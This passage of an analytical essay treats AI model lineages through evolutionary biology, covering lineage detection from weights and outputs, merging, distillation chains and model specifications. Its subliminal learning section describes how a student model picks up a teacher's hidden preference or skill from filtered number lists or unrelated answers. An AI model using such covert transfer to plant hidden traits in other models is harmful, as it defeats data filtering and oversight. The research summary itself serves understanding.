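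Rates can also differ between parents. Suppose that for a quarter of base models, 80% of children change a trait, while for the rest only 4% do. The average rate is still 23%, and parent and child still match 77% of the time, but siblings now match 86% of the time. Such differences are likely, since developers who build on a model with a permissive license have little reason to change the license. Siblings that one person uploads together would also tend to change together, which would make siblings match more often.

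The sibling result is therefore good evidence that changes share a direction, and weaker evidence that they are generally fast. In this simple model, some traits in some trees must change in more than half of the children, but the average can be much lower.

Unlike this simple model, the study's cosine measure combines many terms and gives extra weight to rare ones. The tags also include the name of the model from which a fine-tune derives, so siblings share a tag that their parent cannot have. Laufer and colleagues do not report removing this tag, so some of the siblings' extra similarity may come from the record of their shared parent. Automatically generated model cards could also make siblings alike in ways that do not come from the parent.

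### Labels and what lies beneath them

Metadata is a poor counterpart to DNA, which helps build an organism. Changing a model's license tag from Gemma to MIT doesn't change any of its weights. Tags are more like surnames, which often follow descent but don't cause relatives to resemble each other.

*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a derivative gets from its base model, whatever its label says: most of its knowledge, its way of splitting text into tokens (the fragments it reads and writes), its cultural associations, hidden material such as memorized training data, and the obligations of the base model's license. So a "mutation" from the Gemma license to MIT may be only a wrong label, with the original terms still in force.

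Labels also change more often than the models do. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* found that 5.1% of parent-child pairs had identical tags, while 31.4% had the same set of entries in their configuration files, which describe a model's architecture and settings. Labels could still matter for selection, because people search for models by task and license and may copy the ones with convenient tags. But the sibling result can't show that a derivative behaves like its parent.

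The trees also depend on labels. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a base model is optional and that Hugging Face cannot verify the name given. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on the site named a parent. Several groups have therefore tried to use the models themselves to reconstruct descent.

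### Descent in the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a small difference between two sets of weights suggests that the models are related. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, measured the distance between the weights of each pair of models in a tree of 21. This distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child links separating the pair. Distance is the same in both directions, so to tell parent from child they counted the extreme values among the weights, which tend to become more common in pretraining and rarer in fine-tuning. Their algorithm, MoTHer, then found the tree that best fitted both measures. On four collections of 105 image-recognition models, it got 83% to 100% of the links right, including their direction.

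In one test, these researchers fine-tuned a model three times in the same way, changing only the random seed. The siblings' weights were farther from each other than from their parent's, the reverse of the pattern in the metadata. This happens because two children that each move a distance *d* from their parent in unrelated directions end up about 1.41*d* apart. They end up closer to each other than to the parent only if the angle between their directions is less than 60 degrees. So training on the same material doesn't guarantee that weights change in the same direction, even if the labels change in the same way.

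Real collections contain both patterns. The later atlas paper by Horwitz and colleagues describes sets of models trained from one parent with slightly different settings, in which siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent. MoTHer did much worse on real trees, finding the right parent for 33% of the models in a Qwen2.5-0.5B tree, 19% in a Llama tree and 51% in a tree of Stable Diffusion image generators. The atlas method raised these figures to 79%, 80% and 85%.

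The improvement came partly from regularities in how people share models. Of more than 400,000 documented links, 99.7% ran from an earlier upload to a later one. Almost all quantized models (99.4%) had no children. Without the rule about quantized models, accuracy on the Llama tree fell from 80% to 37%. The researchers scored the method against the parents that uploaders had named, so the test is not a fully independent check on those labels.

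Ritch provides a better check with a measure called Spanner, which can compare models of different sizes and ignores rearrangements of the weights that don't affect the output. It gives an angle between 0, for models that are the same in the respects it measures, and about 1.571, for unrelated ones. With a cutoff that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 82 of 83 known parent-child pairs. It missed the pair in which Meta had made a small Llama model by cutting down a larger one and then training the result by distillation.

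When Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, Spanner's results contradicted only two. In a few other cases, Spanner found a closer relative than the named parent. For example, eight training runs listed as children of Qwen3-1.7B were far closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model from which Qwen3-1.7B derives. The uploader seems to have named a sibling of these runs as their parent. Still, when uploaders do name a parent, the resulting family trees look mostly accurate, at least in this small sample.

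Weights are less informative about descent after long training. Ritch compared two runs of Pythia, a set of research models whose developers published many checkpoints. The runs began with the same random weights and used nearly the same text. The angle between them was 0 at the start, 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end. Ritch takes this as a sign that Spanner detects shared descent rather than shared data. The result also means that two models can start from identical weights and end up looking almost unrelated.

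There are limits to what weights can reveal about official releases. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports that patterns in the weights distinguish independent models, models of the same series, and models with a shared base, in tests on more than 110 pairs. Independent models are hard to tell from models of the same series. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Ritch obtained 0.77 on this task with one of the paper's measures, for which the paper had reported 0.85, and 0.89 with Spanner. Developers had pretrained most of the same-series models separately, so correctly matching two Qwen releases would not show that Alibaba started one from the other's weights.

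### Descent in behavior

A language model's most important traits are in its outputs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a measure of how often two models predict the same next token. Qwen3-0.6B and the base model from which Alibaba made it agree 92% to 94% of the time. However, many tokens are easy to predict, so unrelated models would agree on many of them too.

Test scores are better evidence because they show whether differences persist within a tree. The atlas researchers took 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Only 300 had scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers predicted a model's score by averaging the scores of the five nearest relatives that had known scores. The predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.89, and their average error was 3.1 points, compared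 with 8.5 for a simple baseline. All these models share an ancestor, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between Mistral and other base models. But the method mixes parents, siblings and cousins, so it doesn't measure a parent-offspring slope. Close relatives may also share a developer as well as weights.

Ogawa and colleagues come closer to following a particular trait from parent to child. They built 25 small family trees by fine-tuning models on one task after another, such as mathematics and then translation. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the answers in its training examples, and they assume that the model's children inherit this increase. Since a child has its parent's increases plus a new one, they can also tell which of the two models is the parent.

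The method works without the weights, but only if the tree's root and the tasks involved are known. It found the right parent 74% of the time when tested with the original training examples and 56% with new examples of the same kinds. Guessing would be right about one time in six in most of the trees.

In 22 of 24 checks, a model was still better than the root of the tree at predicting examples that one of its ancestors had trained on. With new examples of the same task, this was true in only 11 of 24. The descendants kept a trace of their ancestors' particular examples more reliably than they kept any general improvement at the task. These experiments are small, but they suggest that heritability could be high for one effect of training and low for another.

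Other methods use only the text that models produce. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) treats a prompt as the counterpart of a gene, and the token with which a model continues it as the counterpart of an allele, one of a gene's variants. The researchers gave 111 open and 45 closed models 128 unfinished passages each and sampled 32 continuations of every passage. They then used a formula from population genetics to compare the models' token frequencies. The formula is again a cosine, this time between probabilities.

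PhyloLM correctly reconstructed the relations among five derivatives of Mistral-7B, although it put the root in the wrong place with a different set of prompts. Its distances also predicted about half of the variance in benchmark scores, even for families left out when fitting the predictor. But the tree-building algorithm always puts every model at the tip of a branch, as if all ancestors were extinct, and Mistral-7B is both an ancestor and one of the models compared. PhyloLM is also less accurate than Spanner at detecting descent. In Ritch's test, it found 66% of the 83 parent-child pairs at the same 1% rate of false matches.

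Ritch's comparison of the two methods shows where similarity in behavior does not match similarity in weights. The table gives median distances, which can be compared only within a column because the scales differ.

| Relation between two models | Distance in weights (Spanner) | Distance in behavior (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
| One is a fine-tune of the other | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| One is the other after much more pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
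| Independent, from the same lab | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Independent, from different labs | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Ordinary fine-tunes are close to their parents in both weights and behavior, which is the best support here for the idea that derivative models inherit from their parents. Continued pretraining moves the weights almost the maximum distance on this scale, yet the model still behaves much like its parent.

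Independently trained models from one lab are no closer in weights than models from different labs, but they behave more alike. A tree built from outputs can therefore suggest descent where there was none. *LLM DNA* (2025) reports that its tree, also based on behavior, generally recovers the actual path of evolution, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But such a tree can place these two releases next to each other whether or not Meta reused any weights.

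## Inheritance through distillation, retraining on outputs and merged weights

Two independently trained models can also behave alike because one learned from the other. A developer can train a model on another model's outputs, combine the weights of several models, or adopt a method that a competitor has published. In each case, the model inherits traits from something other than a single ancestor whose weights the developer modified.

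In biology, horizontal transmission is the passing of traits between lineages rather than from parent to offspring. It is common in bacteria, where one cell can take up a piece of another's DNA, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance, without either cell reproducing. Training an existing model on an unrelated model's outputs is similar, since the student keeps most of its own traits and gains a few new ones. But the student has to reconstruct those in its own weights, while a bacterium receives a specific stretch of DNA. Merging is closer to sexual reproduction because it makes a new model from two or more parents. However, most merging averages the parents' weights, whereas a child gets each gene copy whole from one parent.

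### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from its teacher's outputs even when those outputs don't mention the trait. They named this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never receives the owl prompt, yet afterwards it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

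The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all their weights, but 87% of the time when they were trained through the most restricted kind of adapter, which can change each block of weights in only one direction.

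Whether a transferred trait appears can also depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. With the same prompt at testing, 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, the usual adapter method. The claim about LoRA now looks wrong, because Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also transfers the preference if the student gets far more data. But the sensitivity to context is still a reason to doubt that such traits would survive ordinary use.

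A model can pass on skills this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to over 95%. They then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions and removed everything related to spelling or counting letters. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these answers reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's own answers stayed at 26.6%. When training changed only the attention layers of both the letter-counting model and the fresh copy, which relate words to one another, the copy reached 59.8%.

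The same answers had almost no effect on a model from another family. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the task from direct examples. Cloud and colleagues had also found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs pushes a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. A single small training step shows the idea. Suppose that the teacher's weights have moved a distance and direction *δ* from the shared start, and let *J* describe how outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

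Δ = *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*, so that *δ* · Δ = *η*|*Jδ*|² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the teacher, even if the examples are only numbers. If the models start from different weights, *J* differs between them, so this is no longer guaranteed.

This argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that in this case the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The student learns to produce a similar vector. Of 16 animals tested in a Qwen model, four had vectors that could not change the model's preference, and preferences for those four did not transfer either. Different models represent concepts differently, so a vector that represents owls in one means little in another. Steering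 vectors can't be the whole explanation, since the best one that Dubiński and colleagues could find for letter counting reached only 48.8%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most thorough test of the role of kinship. They used small Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each student, they measured how much more probable the teacher's favorite animal had become than in a matched control.

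| Teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far stronger within one pretrained model. Ritch found that two Pythia runs from the same random weights looked almost unrelated by the end of training, so the second row may reflect shared descent that a comparison of finished weights would miss. The second row's result did not hold in another set of models, OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points within the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points for every other pairing, whether or not the two models had started from the same random weights.

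The advantage of kinship also disappeared when Tang and colleagues changed the method of distillation. The student wrote ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. Animal preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent benefit. But the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even where the text contains none. When the researchers excluded those names from the comparison in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer was therefore probably not hidden in the way a preference in a list of numbers is.

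Kinship in this sense is a matter of degree, and it determines how much a model can learn from data that seems irrelevant. The comparison with bacteria is weakest here, because a resistance gene can be useful to a cell quite unlike the donor, whereas a preference hidden in numbers passes best between models that are already nearly identical. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on text from Fable 5.1, the hidden traits it inherited would depend largely on whether the two models share a pretrained base. Strong transfer could serve as a test of common descent, but an unreliable one, since one of Tang and colleagues' pairings showed a gain of 61 points despite sharing neither starting weights nor data order.

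### Random drift down a line of models

A student model can later become a teacher, and small losses at each step add up. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, analyzes such chains with population genetics, the mathematics of how gene variants become more or less common. The simplest version of the analysis treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills, each with some probability of appearing in an output. The student trains on *n* outputs sampled from its teacher, and its probabilities for the items become their frequencies in that sample.

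That is exactly the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation of genes is a random sample of the one before. If an item makes up 1% of the parent's outputs and the child trains on 100 of them, the item should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. In that case the child lacks the item, and so do all later models that learn only from this line. If the item appears twice, its frequency doubles. Biologists call this kind of change drift, because nothing favors one item over another.

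Gilestro measures diversity as *H*, the probability that two items picked at random from a model's distribution are different. Its decline follows from a short argument. Pick two items from the child's distribution. With probability 1/*n*, both picks land on the same training sample and must be identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability *H*. The expected diversity after *t* generations is therefore

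E[*H*<sub>*t*</sub>] = *H*<sub>0</sub>(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

With 100 samples per generation, expected diversity falls by 1% each generation. After 50 generations it is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of the original, and after 69 it is half. With 1,000 samples, about 95% would remain after 50 generations. These are averages over many possible lines, and any one line could retain more or less. The 100 samples are training examples, so the calculation describes the loss of diversity within one line of models, not competition among 100 models.

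Real data can offset the loss. Gilestro adds *m* samples of verified real data to the *n* inherited ones in every generation, which has the same effect as immigration from a large, unchanging population. Diversity then settles at

*H*<sub>eq</sub> = *H*\* · *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²),

where *H*\* is the diversity of the real data. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, this is close to *H*\* · 2*m*/(2*m* + 1), and *n* has dropped out. One real sample per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95%.

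The share of real data hardly matters because a larger training set weakens drift and the influence of the real samples equally. Drift removes about 1/*n* of the diversity per generation, and the real samples make up about *m*/*n* of the data. Ten real samples keep 95.0% of the diversity when mixed with 100 inherited ones and 95.2% when mixed with 10,000, even though their share falls from 9% to 0.1%.

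But ten samples are not enough to protect rare knowledge. *H* depends mostly on common items, so it can stay high while rare ones disappear. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000, and the child may still lose it. The real data also have to cover the right subject. In a simulation with ten topics, using the whole budget of real data on one topic saved about half of its rare items, but spreading it over all ten saved 7%.

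Trained networks followed this theory only roughly. Some small sequence-generating networks assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. A network that drew handwritten digits favored its most common shapes and lost diversity faster. It went from 30 kinds of digit to one in 15 generations, while adding about 10% real images preserved all 30. Real data reduced the damage in every network tested, which supports the predicted direction of the effect, but the exact numbers apply only to the simulation. Gilestro's multigenerational experiment with language models kept the number of old examples fixed, so it does not test whether their number matters rather than their share of the training data.

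### What merging adds

Whether having several parents helps preserve rare traits depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose one of four parents gives a certain unusual answer 1% of the time and the others never do. If the developer pools their outputs equally, the answer makes up 0.25% of the pool, and a child's training data has a small chance of including it. If the developer instead trains the child on one parent picked at random, that chance is about four times as large when the parent is the one that gives the answer, but zero the other three times out of four. For rare items the two effects cancel, so pooling preserves them no better than picking one parent at random.

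The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin in 1867 that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare improvement would be halved at every cross until it vanished. The objection largely fails under Mendelian inheritance because genes are passed on whole. Weight averaging has a similar problem. A change found in only one of *N* parents shrinks to 1/*N* of its size, although its effect on behavior need not shrink in proportion.

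Sexual reproduction can also bring together useful variants that arose in different individuals, an advantage known as the Fisher-Muller effect. Gilestro found a counterpart in language models. Three adapters on one Qwen base each learned a different family of tasks, and the merged model scored 65% overall, against 59% for the best specialist. With a larger base, the scores were 87% and 81%. On harder tasks, however, plain averaging only matched the best specialist, at 41%, while sending each question to the specialist trained for it scored 50%. This routing avoids dilution because the specialists stay separate, so it resembles teamwork more than reproduction.

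In a further experiment, three lines of Qwen adapters each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lines that had to merge with each other every generation fell from 65% accuracy to 27%. Lines that never merged ended at about 80%, as did lines that could skip a merge whenever keeping the unchanged parent scored better. Merging each line with its own ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66%. This last arrangement has no common equivalent in sexual reproduction, but stored checkpoints make it easy.

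Gilestro also asked when two lines become unable to merge, the way species become unable to interbreed. Merging failed when the parents had learned contradictory conventions, such as sorting an ambiguous list in opposite directions. Long separate training did not cause failure, and specialists trained for up to 12 passes through different tasks merged better than those trained for one. Across 39 pairs, the damage from merging correlated moderately with how often the parents disagreed on the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.45), but it had no detectable relation to the distance between their weight changes.

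The analogy with biology is weaker here than it first appears. In the standard account of how species separate, each line acquires changes that are harmless on their own and clash only in a hybrid. No such incompatibility emerged in the networks, so Gilestro had to train it in. Other expectations also failed. Lines were no more likely to reject merges with partners that had less to offer, and moving a clash of conventions earlier or later did not move the collapse. Merging sped up early learning but did not raise final performance, even when the worst line was regularly replaced by a copy of the best. Gilestro's view that population genetics transfers "almost wholesale" fits the simplified model of inheritance much better than it fits these experiments.

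### Many teachers and borrowed methods

Developers now often combine specialist models through their outputs instead of merging their weights. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, a specialist in the relevant subject assigns its own probabilities to the answer's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model this way, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with five specialists, notes as a reason to avoid weight averaging that improving one subject may make another worse.

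A model can also inherit from the same teachers through both their weights and their outputs. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a small Qwen student had trouble learning from teachers with different training histories when it started from their shared base model. Distillation worked better when the student started from a merge of the teachers' weights.

The method itself has spread between developers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds versions of it in MiMo-V2-Flash and in DeepSeek-V4, which used more than ten teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also finds one at NVIDIA. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites earlier work for its two-teacher version, which is better evidence of borrowing than similarity alone, since developers could invent similar methods independently. The method also varies between developers. Solar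 Open 2's developers compare the student with its teacher over every possible next token, while Motif 3's use only the token the student chose.

Methods can pass horizontally between developers, because engineers can read a report and write their own code. This resembles gene transfer only in that something crosses from one lineage to another. No weights or outputs have to move, so the models that first used a method are not parents of the later ones in any ordinary sense, and two families could adopt all of each other's published methods without having a common ancestor.

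### When the tree becomes a network

When enough traits pass between lineages through merging and distillation, a family tree no longer shows where a model's traits came from. A merge joins two branches, so Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives. Distillation also links models whose weights may be unrelated.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, sets two conditions for calling influence inheritance. The influence must run one way, from ancestor to descendant, and observers must be able to tell who influenced whom and how strongly. Human conversation often fails the first condition because two people can keep changing each other's minds. Finished models usually meet it, since a later model can learn from an earlier release without altering that release's weights.

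The second condition is harder to meet. If someone merges two Qwen derivatives in proportions of 70 to 30, a researcher using the Price equation can credit the parents with 70% and 30% of a descendant. No such proportions exist for a student model that was distilled from twelve specialists and took its starting weights from yet another model. For such cases, Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's warning that "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all".

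It may still be possible to follow one trait at a time. Biologists who study bacteria often draw separate trees for separate genes, because genes in the same cell can have different histories. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes Qwen on answers written by Claude, using a method published by DeepSeek. The new model's weights descend from Qwen, its tone may come from Claude, and the training method came from DeepSeek's engineers. The model therefore has no single parent, and a test for selection on tone would have to count models trained on Claude's answers rather than models derived from Qwen.

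## What is copied from one generation to the next

The model in that example got its weights from Qwen, its tone from Claude's answers and its training method from DeepSeek's engineers, but only the weights were copied directly. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which pass on their structure by copying, from interactors. An interactor deals with its environment as a single unit, and its success or failure affects how many copies of its replicators are made. A deer is an interactor, and its genes are replicators.

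### From vehicles to interactors

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the replicator in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and named three properties that help one succeed. Longevity is how long it lasts, fecundity is how quickly it produces copies, and fidelity is how accurate the copies are. Longevity mainly describes the line of copies rather than any single copy. A DNA molecule rarely outlasts its cell for long, but its sequence can survive for millions of years through repeated copying. Similarly, the drive that holds a model's weights may fail within a few years, but the file lasts as long as someone keeps copying it.

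Dawkins later added two distinctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, while a passive one, such as DNA that a cell never reads, does not. A germ-line replicator, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, could be the ancestor of an endless line of copies, while a dead-end replicator, such as the DNA in a chicken's wing, could not. The chicken itself is not a replicator, because it doesn't copy itself as a whole. Similarly, Claude's running copies are dead ends, while its stored checkpoints can be germ-line.

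Dawkins called the chicken a vehicle, a discrete thing that houses replicators and works like a machine for preserving and spreading them. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins had given replicators two roles, making copies and affecting survival. Hull kept "replicator" for a thing that "passes on its structure directly in replication" and used "interactor" for whatever meets the environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. The word "vehicle" also suggests a carrier steered by the replicators inside it. An interactor doesn't have to house the replicators, which makes the term useful for AI. ChatGPT, for instance, need not contain the document that OpenAI trained it to follow.

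One thing can play both roles. In Spiegelman's test tubes, an RNA molecule was the template for its own copies, and its structure also determined how well it was copied in the presence of a chemical that hinders copying.

A language model can be either the replicator or the interactor, as the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze shows in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. In one arrangement, the replicator is a 1,791-byte program that builds a small neural network and trains it to recite the program. A fixed environment then prompts the network and runs whatever text it outputs. The network is the interactor, because it determines how well the program's text survives. In another, the network outputs a program that copies the network's weights and changes a few of them at random. Mistakes in that program can spoil an offspring, but only changes to the weights pass to later generations,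 so the weights are the replicator.

The first arrangement also includes a nearly passive replicator. When Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores, the networks copied these as well. One mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change. The comments still have some effect, because copying them takes resources. In a longer experiment, two deletions shortened a story in the comments from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer resources.

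Whether a model is a replicator therefore depends on how people or programs make the next one. The table compares four things that developers pass on, using the same questions for each.

| Candidate | How faithful is the copying? | Do variants make a difference? | Do later copies derive from earlier ones? | Interactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, until someone trains the copy further | Yes, they largely determine behavior | Yes for derivatives; seldom disclosed for official releases | The deployed model |
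| Training data and recipes | Can be exact, but developers can edit them for each run | Yes | Probably, within one company | The trained model |
| Specification | Varies greatly from passage to passage | Yes, through training | Yes for OpenAI's; doubtful for Anthropic's | The product |
| Team routines | Hard to measure | Probably | Yes, when staff teach them to others | The company |

### Weights, or patterns within them

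Weights fit the definition of a replicator best. A computer copies the file without error, people alter some copies by fine-tuning them, and the alterations affect how often others copy the result. The matching interactor is the deployed model: the weights, the program that runs them, the system prompt and any safeguards. One set of weights can have two interactors, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the public abandoned Fable 5 because its safety classifiers were annoying, the cause would lie outside the weights.

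Developers of Qwen derivatives copy Qwen's weights by definition. If a company instead trains a successor from random weights, it copies none of the old weights into the new model, and their lineage ends even if millions of copies are still running. This may have happened to Fable 5.1's weights.

In *Darwin’s LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that the replicators are the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make people more likely to copy a model, and that the model as a whole is only their vehicle. bturtel compares these patterns to genes in a genome. A pattern that caused more copying would spread even if it did nothing for users. Similarly, transposons, short stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, can spread without helping the organism.

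Genes can have separate fates because sexual reproduction reshuffles them. Copying a model file does not reshuffle its contents, so a useful pattern and a useless one in the same file are copied equally often. This makes it hard to count each pattern as a separate replicator. Geneticists have had the same difficulty with genes that are usually inherited together, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, strongly linked genes do not behave as separate units in reproduction.

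For plain copying and fine-tuning, the smallest replicator is close to the whole file. Adapters are an exception, because people can copy one without the base model. Merges that take whole layers from different models are another, because a layer can end up in a model without the rest of its original file.

The case for traits as replicators is weaker than the case for patterns. bturtel cites subliminal learning as a way for traits to spread between models without reproduction. But a student model that acquires a liking for owls by training on lists of numbers from a teacher model has to rebuild that preference in its own weights. The student inherits the trait without receiving any structure directly, so the process doesn't meet Hull's definition of a replicator, though it could still matter for evolution.

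### Training data and recipes

A recipe is the code, settings, data and order of stages that a developer uses to train a model. Because all of it is stored in files, the developer can reuse it exactly or change one line. Anthropic describes the data and web crawler behind several Claude releases in nearly identical terms, which suggests that much of its recipe carries over. But copying the procedure for collecting data doesn't copy the data, because the same crawler will find different pages a year later.

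Hintze's text genomes are recipes in this sense, and they show how much a small variant can matter. In one experiment, 100 recipes competed for a fixed amount of computation in each generation. The starting recipe trained its network so badly that only about 5.5% of the texts it produced were exact copies, but after 16 generations 92% were. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, each by deleting a line break and so disabling two lines of settings. One widened the network from 8 units to 9, and the other raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00025. All 88 working recipes in the last generation descended from the same carriers of both mutations.

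Hintze's networks had to output their recipe for it to survive, so a network that learned badly lost it. A company such as Anthropic can instead keep its recipe in a repository, however badly the resulting model performs. Its staff then decide whether to use the recipe again, presumably after testing the model. Hull's scheme still applies, since the trained model is an interactor whose performance affects which recipes people choose to copy.

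Hintze also compared how well a recipe and a model's knowledge pass to an offspring. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model. The offspring started with random weights and was trained on text that the parent generated, with regular training to recite a recipe for repeating the process. After about a billion tokens, most of the recipes it produced worked, and many were exact. After two billion, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks. It kept more of the facts on which the parent's confidence had been highest.

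A short text that the offspring is trained on thousands of times is easier to pass on than everything a model knows. The difference is even greater when a successor is trained from scratch, because the developer can reuse the training recipe exactly, while the new model has to learn all its knowledge again.

### Specifications

A specification influences a model through training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the text as a crucial part of training that "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Two kinds of faithfulness therefore matter: how much of one version's text survives in the next, and how closely the models behave as the text describes.

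OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it since. The revision of October 29, 2026 is a good test of how faithfully the text is copied between versions, because OpenAI presents it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as a reorganization of existing guidance. The new structure rests on five values: faithfulness to what people intend, which comes first, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with many small edits and much rearrangement.

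Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, fundamentally the same. But two sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", are gone. A rule about controlling side effects moved from the root level, which users can't override, to a level they can override.

Style guidance carried over least from one version of OpenAI's Model Spec to the next. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version with separate sections on a warm, empathetic manner and on formatting. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is now retiring most detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer.

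A single percentage for the fidelity of the copy would hide these differences, and it would depend on what one counts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". That edit can alter many sentences without changing any rule, whereas moving the side-effects rule to another level is a tiny edit that changes who may override it. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that even this move makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Geneticists also have to distinguish the size of a change from its effect, since some changes to DNA leave the resulting protein unchanged.

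The pattern of change also looks like conservation in a genome, where the most important genes often vary least between species. This happens largely because organisms with damaged versions of these genes die or leave fewer offspring. The red lines, however, may have survived simply because OpenAI's staff never wanted to change them. Showing that selection preserved them would require evidence that OpenAI had tried versions without them and dropped those versions because the resulting models did badly.

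Anthropic's constitution changed more drastically. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) dates the original to May 2023 and reports that Claude had struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The January 2026 replacement explains the company's intentions and reasons at length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from a simple list. Some old passages may survive, but copying with small errors doesn't turn a list into a long explanation. The practice of training Claude on a written constitution was inherited more faithfully than the wording.

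Anthropic has waived copyright in the new Claude constitution, so a competitor could adopt it word for word for its own models. That copy would be closer to the original than the new constitution is to the old one. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its contributors, so an earlier model can influence a later one through the document even if the two share no weights. The constitution doesn't cover the whole family, because Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

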